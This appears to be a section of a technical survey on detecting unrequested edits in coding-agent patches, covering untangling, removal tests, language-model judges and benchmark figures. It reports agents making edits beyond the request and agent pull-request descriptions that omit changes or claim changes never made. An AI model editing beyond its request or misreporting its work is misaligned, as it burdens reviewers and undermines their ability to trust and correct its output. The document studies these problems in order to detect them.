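Untangling groups the edits in a patch but does not compare them with the request. A scope check must do both, then label each group as requested, supporting (not requested, but needed by a requested edit) or out of scope.

### From groups to verdicts

A complete check has five steps:

1. Divide the patch into groups of edits with an untangling method.
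2. Summarise what each group does and why, working from the code.
3. Compare each summary with the request, and mark the groups that the request asks for.
4. For every other group, test whether the requested edits still work without it. If they don't, the group is supporting.
5. Report the remaining groups to the reviewer, with the evidence against each.

Step 3 has to come before step 4 because a test of need alone would reject some edits the user asked for. For example, if a user asks for clearer log messages, the program runs just as well without them.

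Step 4 also has to check whether the requested edits need a given edit, not just whether something else in the patch does. Suppose the agent had added an automatic retry and a setting for the number of retries. The retry needs the setting, but that doesn't put the setting in scope, because nobody asked for either. A supporting edit may also depend on another, so the edits in scope are the requested ones and everything they depend on, directly or indirectly.

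These steps can repair a grouping that is too fine, but not one that is too coarse. The dependence graphs put the rename in the same group as the fix. A summary of that group would probably describe the timeout fix, which matches the request, and the rename would go unnoticed. If each hunk starts as its own group, the new default timeout is separated from the fix, but step 4 can reconnect them. The table therefore starts from single hunks.

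| Hunk | What it does | Does the request ask for it? | Does the fix need it? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Compares the waiting time with the user's limit | Yes | It is the fix | Requested |
| 2 | Raises the default timeout from 0 to 5 | No | Yes, or default connections drop almost at once | Supporting |
| 3 | Gives the function a `limit` input | No | Yes, the comparison uses it | Supporting |
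| 4 | Tests a 20-second timeout | No | Only by convention | Supporting |
| 5 | Renames `t` to `elapsed` | No | No | Out of scope |
| 6 | Rewords login messages | No | No | Out of scope |

The user reported dropped connections and never mentioned a comparison, so even judging hunk 1 requires recognising that the comparison caused the problem. The report should flag hunks 5 and 6. For hunk 5, it should also offer the corrected line without the rename, `t > limit`.

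### Matching edits to the issue text

Step 3 has a precedent in issue-commit linking, the task of recovering missing links between a project's issues and the commits that resolved them. Shared words are an obvious but unreliable clue. *Back to the Basics* (2025) gives the example of an issue whose task was to upgrade, test and deploy version 11 of a component called nb-javac. The commit that shared the most words with the issue updated nb-javac for version 12 of the Java development kit and was not the fix. In the example patch, the corrected comparison `elapsed > limit` shares no word with the bug report, while an unrequested change to some other timeout would share its most prominent word.

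Linking also identifies only which commit resolves an issue, not whether everything in that commit belongs there. Işık and colleagues addressed this with four labels for a pull request and its issue. "Exact" means that the pull request does everything the issue asks and nothing else. "Missing" means that it leaves something out, "tangling" means that it includes unrelated changes, and the fourth label covers pull requests with both faults. According to *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Classify Pull Request-Issue Alignments*, they found these shares in a sample from Transformers, a machine-learning library:

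| Label | Share of pull requests |
|---|---|
| Exact | 68.04% |
| Missing | 16.5% |
| Tangling | 13.4% |
| Missing and tangling | 2.06% |

About 15% of the pull requests therefore contained unrelated changes. Of the 163 that maintainers merged, 75% were exact, compared with 29% of the 31 they closed without merging.

Işık and colleagues prompted language models to assign the labels. In the later paper, fine-tuning models for the task improved accuracy by an average of 6.15%. It also improved the average F1 over the four labels, which gives rare labels as much weight as common ones, by 14.69%. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) proposes a review agent that would assign the same labels. A reviewer can use a single label for a whole pull request to decide whether to look for extra edits, but not to find them.

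Wang, Xu and He (2026), in *PAIChecker*, looked for the same kind of mismatch in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real Python issues with the developers' fixes and tests. They read all 500 issues and found a mismatch in 68 (13.6%). In 22 of these, the developer's pull request went beyond the issue. For example, one issue in Sphinx, a documentation tool, describes a single problem, but the linked pull request closes three separate issues.

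PAIChecker compares a written description of the change with the issue before it examines any code, because the purpose of a code change is often ambiguous and a description is easier to compare with an issue. Three specialised models each look for a different kind of mismatch, a coordinator combines their findings, and a last stage checks the result against the code. On two other benchmarks, PAIChecker correctly determined whether a pull request matched its issue in up to 92.12% and 91.67% of cases. These figures depend on how common mismatches are. On SWE-bench Verified, a program that always answered "match" would be right 86.4% of the time.

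An agent's pull request often has no description except the agent's own, which may omit the edit that the reviewer needs to know about. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) classified 432 agent pull requests whose descriptions did not fully match the code. The description left out significant changes in 22.0% of them, and in 40.5% of the refactoring pull requests among them. The most common fault, at 45.4%, was describing changes that the agent had not made.

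An automatic score flagged only 1.7% of the study's 23,247 pull requests as strongly inconsistent. The score relies on simple clues, such as a description that mentions tests when no test file has changed. In a manual check, it found 55% of the clear mismatches, and 74% of its flags were right.

Language models can compare a description with the code more directly, but they raise many false alarms. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six open-weight models on real commits, some with messages altered to be wrong, for example by leaving out a significant change. On average, the models caught 86% of the wrong messages but accepted only 64% of the correct ones. They did worse on false statements of purpose than on wrong file names or operations, which is discouraging for a scope check because it has to compare purposes.

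*Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) found that agents describe individual commits better than people do, while people are better at summarising whole pull requests. It may therefore help to have a model summarise each group of edits separately from the code, instead of relying on the agent's account of the whole patch.

### RefUntangle: keep, repair or remove

The closest existing system to the full procedure is RefUntangle, which Tian and colleagues built after their study of refactorings in agent patches. It needs no untangling step, because RefactoringMiner supplies a list of the refactorings in a patch and RefUntangle judges each one separately. A language model receives the issue, the patch and the list, and answers two questions about each refactoring:

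- Necessity: does the fix depend on this refactoring, or is it unrelated clean-up?
- Safety: is the refactoring correct and complete, with every affected call updated?

RefUntangle keeps refactorings that are necessary and safe, and repairs those that are necessary but unsafe. It removes unnecessary refactorings, even safe ones. The model then rewrites the patch accordingly. Tian and colleagues ran RefUntangle with two models on the agent patches that contained at least one refactoring.

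| Judgement | Action | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessary and safe | Keep | 583 (32.17%) | 835 (35.29%) |
| Necessary but unsafe | Repair | 396 (21.85%) | 154 (6.51%) |
| Unnecessary but safe | Remove | 209 (11.53%) | 408 (17.24%) |
| Unnecessary and unsafe | Remove | 624 (34.44%) | 969 (40.96%) |
| Total | | 1,812 | 2,366 |

DeepSeek labeled about 46% of the refactorings unnecessary, and Gemini labeled about 58% unnecessary. DeepSeek labeled 40% of the necessary refactorings unsafe, compared with 16% for Gemini.

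The order of the two models reverses when patches are counted. DeepSeek flagged at least one refactoring as unnecessary or unsafe in 561 of 787 patches (71.28%), and Gemini did so in 399 of 791 (50.44%). The refactorings Gemini flagged must therefore be concentrated in fewer patches. Both percentages exclude the many patches with no refactoring. Of all 3,691 agent patches, DeepSeek flagged about 15% and Gemini about 11%.

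The totals don't show how often the two models agreed about the same refactoring. The models also did not judge the same set, because DeepSeek could not process four patches that were too long for it. This may explain some of the gap between 1,812 and 2,366. The paper gives Gemini's total as 2,263 in the text but 2,366 in the table.

Tian and colleagues did not check the judgements against a large set of human labels, and they acknowledge that even experienced developers may find such cases subjective. The number of rejections is probably inflated, because the prompt requires the model to mark any listed refactoring it cannot find in the patch as unnecessary and unsafe.

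RefUntangle worked well on the Gson patch, in which an agent had overwritten the top of a source file with part of a test class. The model classified the supposed class move as unnecessary and unsafe, so RefUntangle removed it and restored the top of the file. The model classified an added parameter as necessary but unsafe, because the surrounding code was damaged. The rewriting step left the parameter unchanged, and the patch then compiled and passed all the tests.

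To measure the effect more broadly, Tian and colleagues rewrote the patches that needed changes, except those that already resolved their issue or were too long for the model.

| Result | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Patches rewritten | 476 | 370 |
| Compiled before | 94 (19.75%) | 70 (18.92%) |
| Compiled after | 141 (29.62%) | 174 (47.03%) |
| Stopped compiling | 6 | 6 |
| Newly passed all tests | 6 | 16 |

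The large gain in compiling patches is weak evidence that the models correctly judged which edits were necessary. The rewriting prompt includes an instruction to make sure the patch compiles, so the model may have fixed errors unrelated to refactoring. Tian and colleagues did not report a fair comparison, in which the same model is given the same patches and asked only to repair them. They also left out patches that already worked, so the results don't show how often RefUntangle would break a good patch by removing part of it.

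In a Java version of the example patch, RefactoringMiner would list the added input in hunk 3 and the rename in hunk 5. A good judge would keep the input and remove the rename. Since the model writes a new patch, it could also produce `t > limit`, which can't be produced by reverting hunks. But the reworded login messages in hunk 6 would never reach the judge, because they are not a refactoring.

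### Removing edits and rerunning the tests

Step 4 can also use tests instead of a model's opinion. A program reverts one group, rebuilds the software and reruns the tests. If a test fails, something it checks depends on that group. The idea comes from delta debugging, which shrinks an input that makes a program fail by removing pieces and leaving each one out if the program still fails without it.

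Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, applied removal tests to 6,728 patches in which 18 recent models had solved SWE-bench Verified tasks. They divided each patch into blocks of neighbouring changed lines and reverted one block at a time. For a patch with *n* blocks, the share of needed blocks is:

necessity = (1/*n*) Σ need(*u*)

Here need(*u*) is 1 if the tests fail without block *u*, and 0 if they still pass. In the worked example, an agent has to make a date parser return `None` for empty text. Its patch contains the fix, a type check, a renamed variable and a debugging message. Only the fix is needed to pass the tests, so the necessity is 1/4.

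A necessity of 1 means that no single block can be removed on its own, but it might still be possible to remove two together. If an agent adds a function and a call to it, reverting the function alone breaks the call, so the function looks necessary even if the program would work without both. Testing every combination would solve this, but six blocks already have 64 combinations. Grouping related edits first requires fewer tests, because the function and its call can then be reverted together. Untangling is therefore useful even when tests are used to judge which edits are necessary.

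The table shows what would happen if a program reverted each hunk of the example patch by itself.

| Hunk reverted | Tests | Result | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, the comparison | Fail | Needed | Yes |
| 2, the default timeout | Pass, unless a test uses the default | Not needed | No |
| 3, the `limit` input | Fail | Needed | Yes |
| 4, the new test | Pass | Not needed | No |
| 5, the rename | Fail, because `elapsed` no longer exists | Needed | No |
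| 6, the login messages | Pass | Not needed | Yes |

Only half of the results are correct. Hunk 2 is the most dangerous error, because the new test sets its own timeout and would pass while every user with the default setting lost their connection. Removing a test is unlikely to make the others fail, so hunk 4 needs a separate rule. Goel and colleagues report test edits separately from code. For hunk 5, the program would have to restore the old name everywhere before rerunning the tests. The blocks in Goel and colleagues' study merge changes that are only one unchanged line apart, so hunks 1, 3 and 5 would fall in a single block and the rename would not be isolated.

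### What passing tests cannot show

By the removal test, an average of 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in developers' own fixes for the same issues. These per-patch averages are low partly because many patches have only one code block, which is needed by definition. When all blocks are counted together, 33% of the developers' blocks were removable. The tests probably missed much of what those blocks did, since it is unlikely that a third of the developers' work served no purpose.

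To check, Goel and colleagues had GPT-6.1 Sol write short scripts that call the changed code and print the results. They ran each script on the full patch, on the patch without the block in question and on the developer's fix. If the developer's fix behaved like the full patch, they counted the block as needed after all. For 3,559 agent blocks that had failed the removal test, the results were:

| Behaviour of the developer's fix | Share of blocks |
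|---|---|
| Like the full patch | 35.5% |
| Like the patch without the block | 44.6% |
| Mixed, or unlike either | 8.5% |
| No difference found | 11.5% |

A reviewer relying on tests alone would therefore have rejected many blocks that did the same thing as untested parts of the developer's fix. The 44.6% are more likely to be out of scope, but some may belong to a valid alternative fix. As *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* advises, a reference patch is only a point of comparison, and a reviewer still has to check whether the extra code is needed for integration.

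The same scripts reduced the unneeded share of developers' code to 3%. That figure appears to be an average per patch, since the counts work out to about 5% of all blocks. It is also biased in the developers' favor, because each developer's fix served as its own reference, so any block that changed the printed results automatically counted as needed.

Tests can also require edits that nobody requested. In the Sphinx example, the benchmark's tests come from a pull request that closed three issues, so an agent that resolves only the issue in the request may fail them. A removal test that relies on those tests could classify a fix for one of the other two issues as needed, even though it is outside the request.

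A reviewer checking a new patch would not have the benchmark's tests, so Goel and colleagues tried three methods that work without them. The first kept the patch as it stood when the agent's own tests first passed. This made almost no difference (average necessity rose from 0.700 to 0.710) because most of the unneeded code was already there. The second had a model, usually the one that had written the patch, justify each hunk of the finished patch in light of the issue and drop those it could not justify. The third used a program to remove each block that was not needed to pass the agent's own tests or the project's existing tests. The table compares the second and third methods.

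| Measure | Model justifies each hunk | Removal tests | Both agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches covered | 6,345 | 2,495 | 2,344 |
| Precision | 65.7% | 46.3% | 67.7% |
| Recall | 35.5% | 67.3% | 27.1% |
| Patches that still work | 98.2% | 89.1% | 98.3% |

Precision and recall here are calculated using the benchmark's tests and the extra scripts, not human judgment, to determine which code is unneeded. Goel and colleagues have prepared 80 blocks for people to label, but have no human labels yet.

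Removal tests found nearly twice as much unneeded code, but more than half of what they removed was needed. The 89.1% figure also overstates their safety. Of the 2,495 patches, 1,468 had only one code block, which the program never removed. Removal could only break the other 1,027, and it broke about a quarter of them. If a removal test marks a block as unneeded, that is a reason to show the block to a reviewer, but not to delete it automatically.

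The model's justifications were more selective. Among blocks that were not needed to pass the tests, models dropped 40.5% of those where the developer's fix behaved like the patch without the block, but only 14.7% of those where it behaved like the full patch. Models can evidently distinguish, at least partly, which untested edits belong to a fix. They still missed nearly two thirds of the unneeded code, and dropping a block only when the removal tests also showed it was unneeded raised precision by just two points over the model alone.

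### Requests that leave the boundary open

Some requests don't contain enough information for any of these verdicts. One small experiment used a program in which a returns queue and a warehouse queue share the code that handles priorities. Agents were given a ticket to add an "expedite" priority, but neither the ticket nor the code base established whether it was for returns only or both queues. In five of the nine runs, the agent asked which was meant and stopped. In the other four, it changed the code without asking, twice for returns only and twice in the shared code. All four patches passed every test.

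When the ticket stated the boundary, agents chose the right place in all 12 runs of an earlier comparison. The experiment covers one invented scenario and three agent set-ups, and the experimenter chose to treat a question as the correct response. Still, it illustrates why removal tests cannot settle cases where the request leaves the boundary open. The tests checked that existing priorities still worked, but they could not check where the new one should apply because the ticket didn't specify that. The smaller edit is not automatically safer either, because changing only the returns queue would be incomplete if the user meant both. For an open request, a scope check should return a question to the user instead of a verdict.

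Having more models discuss a patch may lead to more out-of-scope edits. *Adversarial Review* (2026) tests a system in which a reviewer and a critic, both language models, question a coding agent's plan. One task was to add a `header_rows` option to a table writer in Astropy, an astronomy library. A single agent solved it with a 24-line patch. With the reviewer and critic, the agent also removed an existing variable and added a method for reading tables. The paper attributes these extra changes to the reviewer's speculation about what would happen if a user called `read()` separately. The critic did not object that they were out of scope, and the patch failed the hidden tests. That failure shows that the longer patch was faulty, but not that every addition was unnecessary.

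Users can also list the files an agent may change before it starts. A developer's post on the forum of the code editor Cursor, *Cursor agent keeps editing files I didn't ask it to*, presents a small tool that compares such a list with the files the agent changed. The post gives no accuracy figures. On the example patch, the tool would flag hunk 6 if the user had listed only the network code, its tests and the configuration file. It would miss the rename, which is in a listed file. If the user had forgotten to list the configuration file, the tool would also flag the new default timeout, which the fix needs.

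The lists that Eun and colleagues gave their agent can cover some supporting edits in advance. A separate agent drew up each list from records of which files usually change together for a given kind of task, so it could mark a test as required even if the request never mentioned one. With the lists, the number of fully acceptable patches rose from 9 to 18 out of 40. Eun and colleagues don't say what an agent should do when a necessary file is missing from the list. In the timeout example, an agent that obeyed an incomplete list would leave the default at 0, while one that ignored the list could change the default but could also reword the login messages.

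## How well these methods would flag agent patches

Researchers have tested nearly all untangling methods only on human commits. The main exception is *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents*, in which Jiang, Kim and colleagues (October 2026) divided 131 patches written by an agent running Claude Opus 4.6. Their results show that untangling can work on agent patches, but they don't show whether it can find edits that nobody requested.

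### Dividing agent patches into runnable commits

The patches come from SWE-CI, a benchmark in which agents develop a Python project over several rounds. In each round, one agent turns failing tests into written requirements and another changes the code to meet them. Jiang and colleagues used the total change from the first version to the last as the patch, so one patch can include changes for requirements from several rounds. The median patch has 21 hunks in seven files and adds 350 lines.

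RucTangle turns a patch into an ordered series of commits and requires the project to be runnable after each one. "Runnable" means that the testing tool pytest can find and load the project's tests, not that the tests pass. In one example, one edit replaces the entry `local` with `sqlite` in a list of available backends, and another changes the default backend from `local` to `sqlite`. Committing either edit alone makes the program look up a missing entry as soon as it loads, so the two belong in the same commit.

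RucTangle works in a loop of proposing, running and revising:

1. An agent reads the patch and the project, then proposes an ordered list of commits with a message for each. It can split a large change, such as a whole new file, into smaller ones.
2. RucTangle checks that every change is in exactly one commit. It then applies the commits in order and tries to load the tests after each one.
3. If a version fails, RucTangle first tries a different order. If that doesn't help, the agent receives the error message and revises the plan, up to twice. As a last resort, RucTangle merges the faulty commit with the ones after it until the code runs.

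The table compares RucTangle with Atomizer, two simple rules, and Armchr, an open-source tool that combines dependency analysis with a language model. The last column gives the average share of tests that pass on the final code but fail at an intermediate step.

| Method | Commits per patch (mean) | Histories runnable throughout | Tests broken along the way |
|---|---|---|---|
| One commit per file | 11.2 | 72.5% | 20.9% |
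| One commit per hunk | 29.7 | 62.6% | 32.4% |
| Armchr | 6.5 | 79.4% | 16.4% |
| Atomizer | 7.5 | 73.8% | 20.7% |
| RucTangle | 8.6 | 100% | 1.7% |

For the other methods, between 20.6% and 37.4% of histories therefore contained at least one version that would not run. RucTangle's 100% was close to guaranteed, because it can always merge commits until the code runs. Leaving the whole patch in one commit would also score 100%. Only one of RucTangle's 131 histories was a single commit, which matters more than its 100% score.

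RucTangle took just under five minutes per patch. Jiang and colleagues' Python version of Atomizer took about 26 minutes, compared with about a minute per commit in Atomizer's original tests on C# and Java. Untangling may therefore take longer on agent patches than the earlier figures suggest.

RucTangle has to reproduce the original patch exactly, so it separates edits but never removes one. The number of commits it returns would also be useless as a warning sign, because flagging every patch it splits into more than one commit would flag 130 of the 131 patches, and much of the separated work was presumably requested.

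The runnability check would treat the rename in the example patch differently depending on the language. A commit containing only hunk 5 would leave the old comparison using `t`, which no longer exists. Python raises this error only when the function runs, so the tests would still load and RucTangle could leave the rename in its own commit. A Java compiler would reject that version, so a similar check for Java would probably merge the rename with the fix.

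### Using the commits to repair faulty patches

Jiang and colleagues also tested whether untangled commits help agents repair bugs, in an evaluation called TangleEval. They collected 453 patches from six models. Each patch broke tests that had passed before. Other models then tried to repair the damage, with or without RucTangle's commits. An attempt succeeds if it fixes all the broken tests and breaks no others, and pass@1 is the share of attempts that succeed.

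| Repair model | Patches | pass@1 without commits | pass@1 with RucTangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 453 | 26.9% | 31.3% |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning | 453 | 30.8% | 36.0% |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 150 | 29.3% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3.7-Flash | 150 | 50.0% | 53.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 150 | 61.3% | 61.3% |
| GPT-6-Luna | 150 | 50.0% | 48.7% |

The first two models made three attempts per patch and the others made one, so the smaller differences in the lower rows could be chance. GPT-6-Luna's drop is two repairs. The two models that gained nothing still fixed the original failures more often with the commits, but GPT-6-Luna also broke other tests more often (43.3% of attempts, up from 34.0%).

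Some of the gain may come from `git bisect`. RucTangle's commits are runnable, so Jiang and colleagues could bisect them to find the commit that probably caused the failure, and they gave the repair model this result too. Commits from Armchr and Atomizer, without a bisection result, raised pass@1 by only 0.5 to 1.9 percentage points. Commit size may also matter. When the researchers merged neighbouring commits to halve their number, Nemotron's pass@1 fell from 34.9% to 31.8% on a sample of 150 patches.

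None of these measurements compares an edit with the request. An unrequested feature that loads properly and breaks no test would count as a success in the first experiment and would need no repair in the second.

### How many flags would be right

A detector's usefulness depends on how many patches contain an out-of-scope edit. Suppose 11% do, and a detector correctly classifies 90% of the patches with such an edit and 90% of those without. Of 1,000 patches, 110 contain an out-of-scope edit, and the detector flags 99 of them. It also wrongly flags 89 of the 890 clean patches. Of its 188 flags, 99 are correct, a precision of 53%.

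In general, if *b* is the share of patches with an out-of-scope edit (the base rate), *r* is the detector's recall and *f* is the share of clean patches it wrongly flags:

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

The table repeats the calculation for 1,000 patches with other values. The base rates, recalls and false alarm rates are assumptions, except for the 37% false alarm rate, which is the share of single-purpose human commits that Flexeme wrongly split.

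| Base rate | Recall | False alarm rate | Right flags | Wrong flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 90% | 10% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 11% | 90% | 10% | 99 | 89 | 53% |
| 25% | 90% | 10% | 225 | 75 | 75% |
| 11% | 60% | 1% | 66 | 9 | 88% |
| 11% | 90% | 37% | 99 | 329 | 23% |

When most patches are clean, reducing false alarms improves precision far more than finding a few more bad patches. The detector in the fourth row misses 44 of the 110 patches with an out-of-scope edit, but most of its flags would be correct.

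Gong and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared two ways to find agent pull requests whose descriptions clearly did not match the code. Their published scores imply that 42 of the 600 descriptions they labelled by hand (7%) were clear mismatches. A language model that compares texts by meaning found 79% of these, but only 8% of its flags were correct. Their simpler score found fewer, but 74% of its flags were correct because it wrongly flagged only about eight of the other 558 descriptions.

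The 11% base rate is close to what Tian and colleagues found when they used Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. The model flagged a refactoring to remove or repair in 399 of 3,691 patches. This count includes some refactorings that the fix needed but the agent had done badly, and it omits all unrequested edits that aren't refactorings, so the real rate could be well above or below 11%.

How well these methods would flag agent patches also depends on what a project counts as out of scope. Goel and colleagues found that 81.5% of successful agent patches on SWE-bench Verified edit a test file, so a project that treated every unrequested test as out of scope would flag most of them. Rejecting those tests could be a mistake, because the agents' tests caught 68.1% of the small bugs that the researchers planted in the patched code, while the existing tests in the same files caught 45.6%.

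Base rates differ between agents too. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved nearly the same share of these tasks (80.6% and 81.4%), but Gemini's patches averaged 1.23 code blocks that the benchmark's tests did not need, compared with 0.34 for Sonnet's. The same detector would probably be more precise on Gemini's patches. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* recommends measuring a baseline for each combination of model and agent software, which would also give a project its own base rate.

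A detector that classifies each hunk separately needs an even lower error rate. If it wrongly flags 1% of in-scope hunks and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm on 19% of clean patches with 21 hunks. If it wrongly flags 10%, that share rises to 89%.

### What carries over from human commits

A scope check on an agent patch has a clear advantage over most studies of human commits, because the request is written down. However, the opening prompt may not contain all of it. Lin and colleagues point out that developers also steer agents with follow-up requests and corrections, so the check needs the whole conversation.

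The session log should also help because it records the order of the edits, which a finished commit does not. Dias and colleagues used this order as one of their clues. Using such logs, Goel and colleagues exactly reconstructed 96.7% of the sessions on SWE-bench Verified and traced each block of code to the step that last changed it.

Their results also suggest that the order of edits would be of limited help in finding unneeded code. Of 3,987 unneeded code blocks, agents wrote only 154 (4%) while exploring or debugging. They wrote 83% while making the fix and another 11% while revising it. A log of edits could expose forgotten debugging code, but finished patches rarely contain any. It would probably help much less in separating an extra check from a fix, because an agent may write both in the same step.

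Agent patches are also larger than human ones, though much of the difference comes from tests. On SWE-bench Verified, the median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but only 1.09 times as many outside test files. Size is a bigger problem in feature work. Patches for DeepSWE, a benchmark of 113 long tasks in five languages, had about six times as many blocks. Code made up 58% of the extra edits in DeepSWE, compared with 21% in SWE-bench Verified.

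Methods developed on one kind of patch may also do worse on another. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) describes a test of nine tools that check whether automatically generated bug fixes are correct. On 1,988 patches from a different repair program, the tools based on similarity or trained classifiers were less accurate, and those that ran the code rejected some complex but correct fixes. An untangling classifier trained on human commits could similarly lose accuracy on agent patches, but nobody appears to have measured this.

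Few of the specialised tools work outside Java, C# and Python, and Jiang and colleagues tested RucTangle only on Python. The published accuracy figures for language models also come mainly from tests on code in these three languages.

Another difficulty is that agents describe their own work. Ogenrwot and Businge scored how closely pull request descriptions match the code in meaning. The average was 0.94 for agents and 0.93 for people on one measure, and 0.83 and 0.78 on another. An agent can accurately describe an edit that nobody asked for, so a close match doesn't show that the edit was in scope.

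A description may even make a harmful edit seem justified, as in one of the repair experiments by Jiang and colleagues. An agent had deleted code that adds line breaks to a program's help text, which broke eight tests. RucTangle isolated the deletion, but its own commit message called the line breaks "redundant". In one attempt, the repair model found the deleted code and repeatedly proposed restoring it. But it kept returning to the message, considered whether the tests were wrong instead, and ran out of steps without changing anything. A model that checks scope could probably be misled in the same way.

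### Which methods suit which edits

The table rates how well each family of methods would isolate an unrequested edit in a patch that also contains requested work. "Good" means the method would usually isolate the edit, "fair" means it would do so only sometimes or with many false alarms, and "poor" means it would usually miss the edit or group it with the requested work. The ratings are inferences from the evidence in this and earlier sections, because no study has compared all the families on these kinds of edit.

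| Kind of edit | File and history rules | Refactoring and formatting detectors | Dependence graphs | Trained classifiers | Language models given the request | Removal tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refactoring | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair | Poor |
| Formatting | Poor | Good | Poor | Poor | Fair | Good |
| Defensive code | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair |
| Dependencies and configuration | Fair | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair |
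| Extra features | Fair | Poor | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair |
| Changed behaviour | Poor | Poor | Poor | Poor | Fair | Fair |

The detectors are rated "good" for finding refactorings and formatting changes, but a separate check is still needed to determine whether the request called for them. File rules do better on configuration and extra features because these are often in separate files, but many supporting edits are in separate files too.

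Dependence graphs tend to group renames and defensive checks with the fix, but they can separate out a feature that shares little code with it. Trained classifiers use much of the same information, so they get the same ratings as dependence graphs.

The rating for language models on extra features is the most optimistic in the table. A model can usually state the purpose of a new feature and compare it with the request, but no published test measures this separately. The other ratings in that column are only "fair" because the models in Goel and colleagues' study, which reviewed patches hunk by hunk, found just over a third of the unneeded code.

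Removal tests can flag defensive code when no test depends on it, but they will also flag a necessary check that nobody has tested. Code that the tests don't need can still do harm, because it can change what the program does. In the extra scripts that Goel and colleagues ran, removing such a block usually changed the program's behavior, for example whether it raised an error on some inputs.

No single method in the table covers the whole example patch. Hunk 5 needs a refactoring detector, hunk 6 a file rule, and hunk 2 a language model that is given the request. A sensible tool would run them in roughly this order, since the detectors take little compute and leave fewer edits for the model to check.

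### Warning reviewers, blocking merges and scoring agents

Detection errors would do the least harm if the detector only warned reviewers. With the assumptions behind the 53% figure, a reviewer would check 188 of 1,000 patches and find an out-of-scope edit in 99 of them. Checking them could be worthwhile if each warning identified a specific hunk and gave a reason, so that the reviewer could dismiss false alarms quickly. Reviewers might also read unflagged patches less carefully, even though 11 of those would contain an out-of-scope edit. At a precision of 16%, most reviewers would probably start ignoring the warnings.

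Automatic blocking needs much higher precision. The same detector would block 89 clean patches in every 1,000, and developers would soon look for a way around it. Blocking makes more sense for rules that leave little room for judgement, such as a list of files the agent must not change.

Eun and colleagues distinguish lists that advise an agent from lists that its tools enforce. Their own lists were only advice. In an enforced version, the agent could read a protected file, but its tools would block edits to it unless someone approved an extension to the list. The approval step is important because some failures in their pilot happened when the list was too narrow.

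File lists may also do more than point the agent to the right place. In 21 of the 40 tasks, the agent edited at least one of the same files with and without the list. Extra edits in those tasks still fell from 29 without the list to 9 with it.

A benchmark score can tolerate more errors because it averages over many patches. If the detector's error rates are known, a researcher can even correct for them. With *q* as the share of patches flagged, the estimated base rate is:

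*b* = (*q* − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

In the example, the detector flags 18.8% of patches, so the estimate is (0.188 − 0.10)/(0.90 − 0.10) = 0.11, which is the true rate. But this works only if the detector's error rates are the same for every agent. A hunk-level detector has more chances to raise a false alarm on a longer patch, so an agent that writes longer patches would get a worse score than it should.

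The choice of reference can also reverse a comparison between agents and developers. In Goel and colleagues' study, the share of needed code was 2.3 percentage points higher for agents than for developers when only the benchmark's tests determined which code was needed. When the researchers added their behaviour scripts, which favour the developers, the agents' share was 4.5 points lower than the developers'.

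A scope score also needs to be reported with a measure of task completion, since an agent that changes nothing makes no out-of-scope edits. On DeepSWE, models that solved more tasks tended to leave a larger share of unneeded code (a rank correlation of −0.59 between the share of tasks solved and the share of code needed). Ranking agents by scope alone would therefore tend to favour those that solve fewer tasks.

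### Labels for agent edits

Measuring a detector properly would require a set of agent patches in which people had labelled each hunk as requested, supporting or out of scope. Existing evaluations come close in different ways, but none of them provides this:

| Evaluation | What it labels or measures | What is missing for a scope check |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Whether each agent run included an unauthorised action | Labels for individual edits in a patch |
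| Eun and colleagues | Which files each of 40 tasks should change | Labels within a file |
| Goel and colleagues | Whether the tests pass without each block | Human judgements |

Other benchmarks measure scope indirectly. *SWE-Serve* (2026) counts the extra files, functions and lines in an agent's patch compared with the change developers merged, but cautions that a correct solution may have a different scope. *CodeTaste* (2026) tests agents on refactoring and includes a precision score for how well a patch avoids unrelated changes. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) has a model write scoring criteria for each task, including four to eight that reward small changes tied to the task and penalise edits to unrelated files.

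*SWE-Chain* (2026) has the most suitable labelling scheme. A language model uses the release notes for a new version of a library to assign each hunk of the update to the tasks that hunk supports. Hunks that match no task are labelled "others", and documentation-only changes have their own label. A hunk can support several tasks, which would help with lines that serve two purposes. But the hunks come from library updates, not from an agent's response to a request.

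Goel and colleagues compared their removal tests with a rough stand-in for human labels: whether a code block was outside every function that the developer's fix had changed. Of the 14,591 agent blocks, 2,607 were outside those functions. The removal tests flagged 62% of these, and 43% of all the blocks they flagged were outside those functions. Block size was no better than chance at identifying such blocks. This comparison would still count the rename in the example patch as acceptable, because the rename is in the same function as the fix.

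Two language models have suggested labels for the 80 blocks that humans have not yet labelled, and their suggestions match on 72. The human labellers can overrule these suggestions, but seeing them may bias the final labels towards the models' answers.

Independent human labels would also leave some doubt. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* describes an experiment in which 35 professional developers judged whether 189 bug fixes were correct, with five judgements per fix. All five judgements agreed for only 62.4% of the fixes. Scope depends more on a project's conventions than correctness does, so agreement on scope could well be lower, and a test set would need several labels for each hunk.
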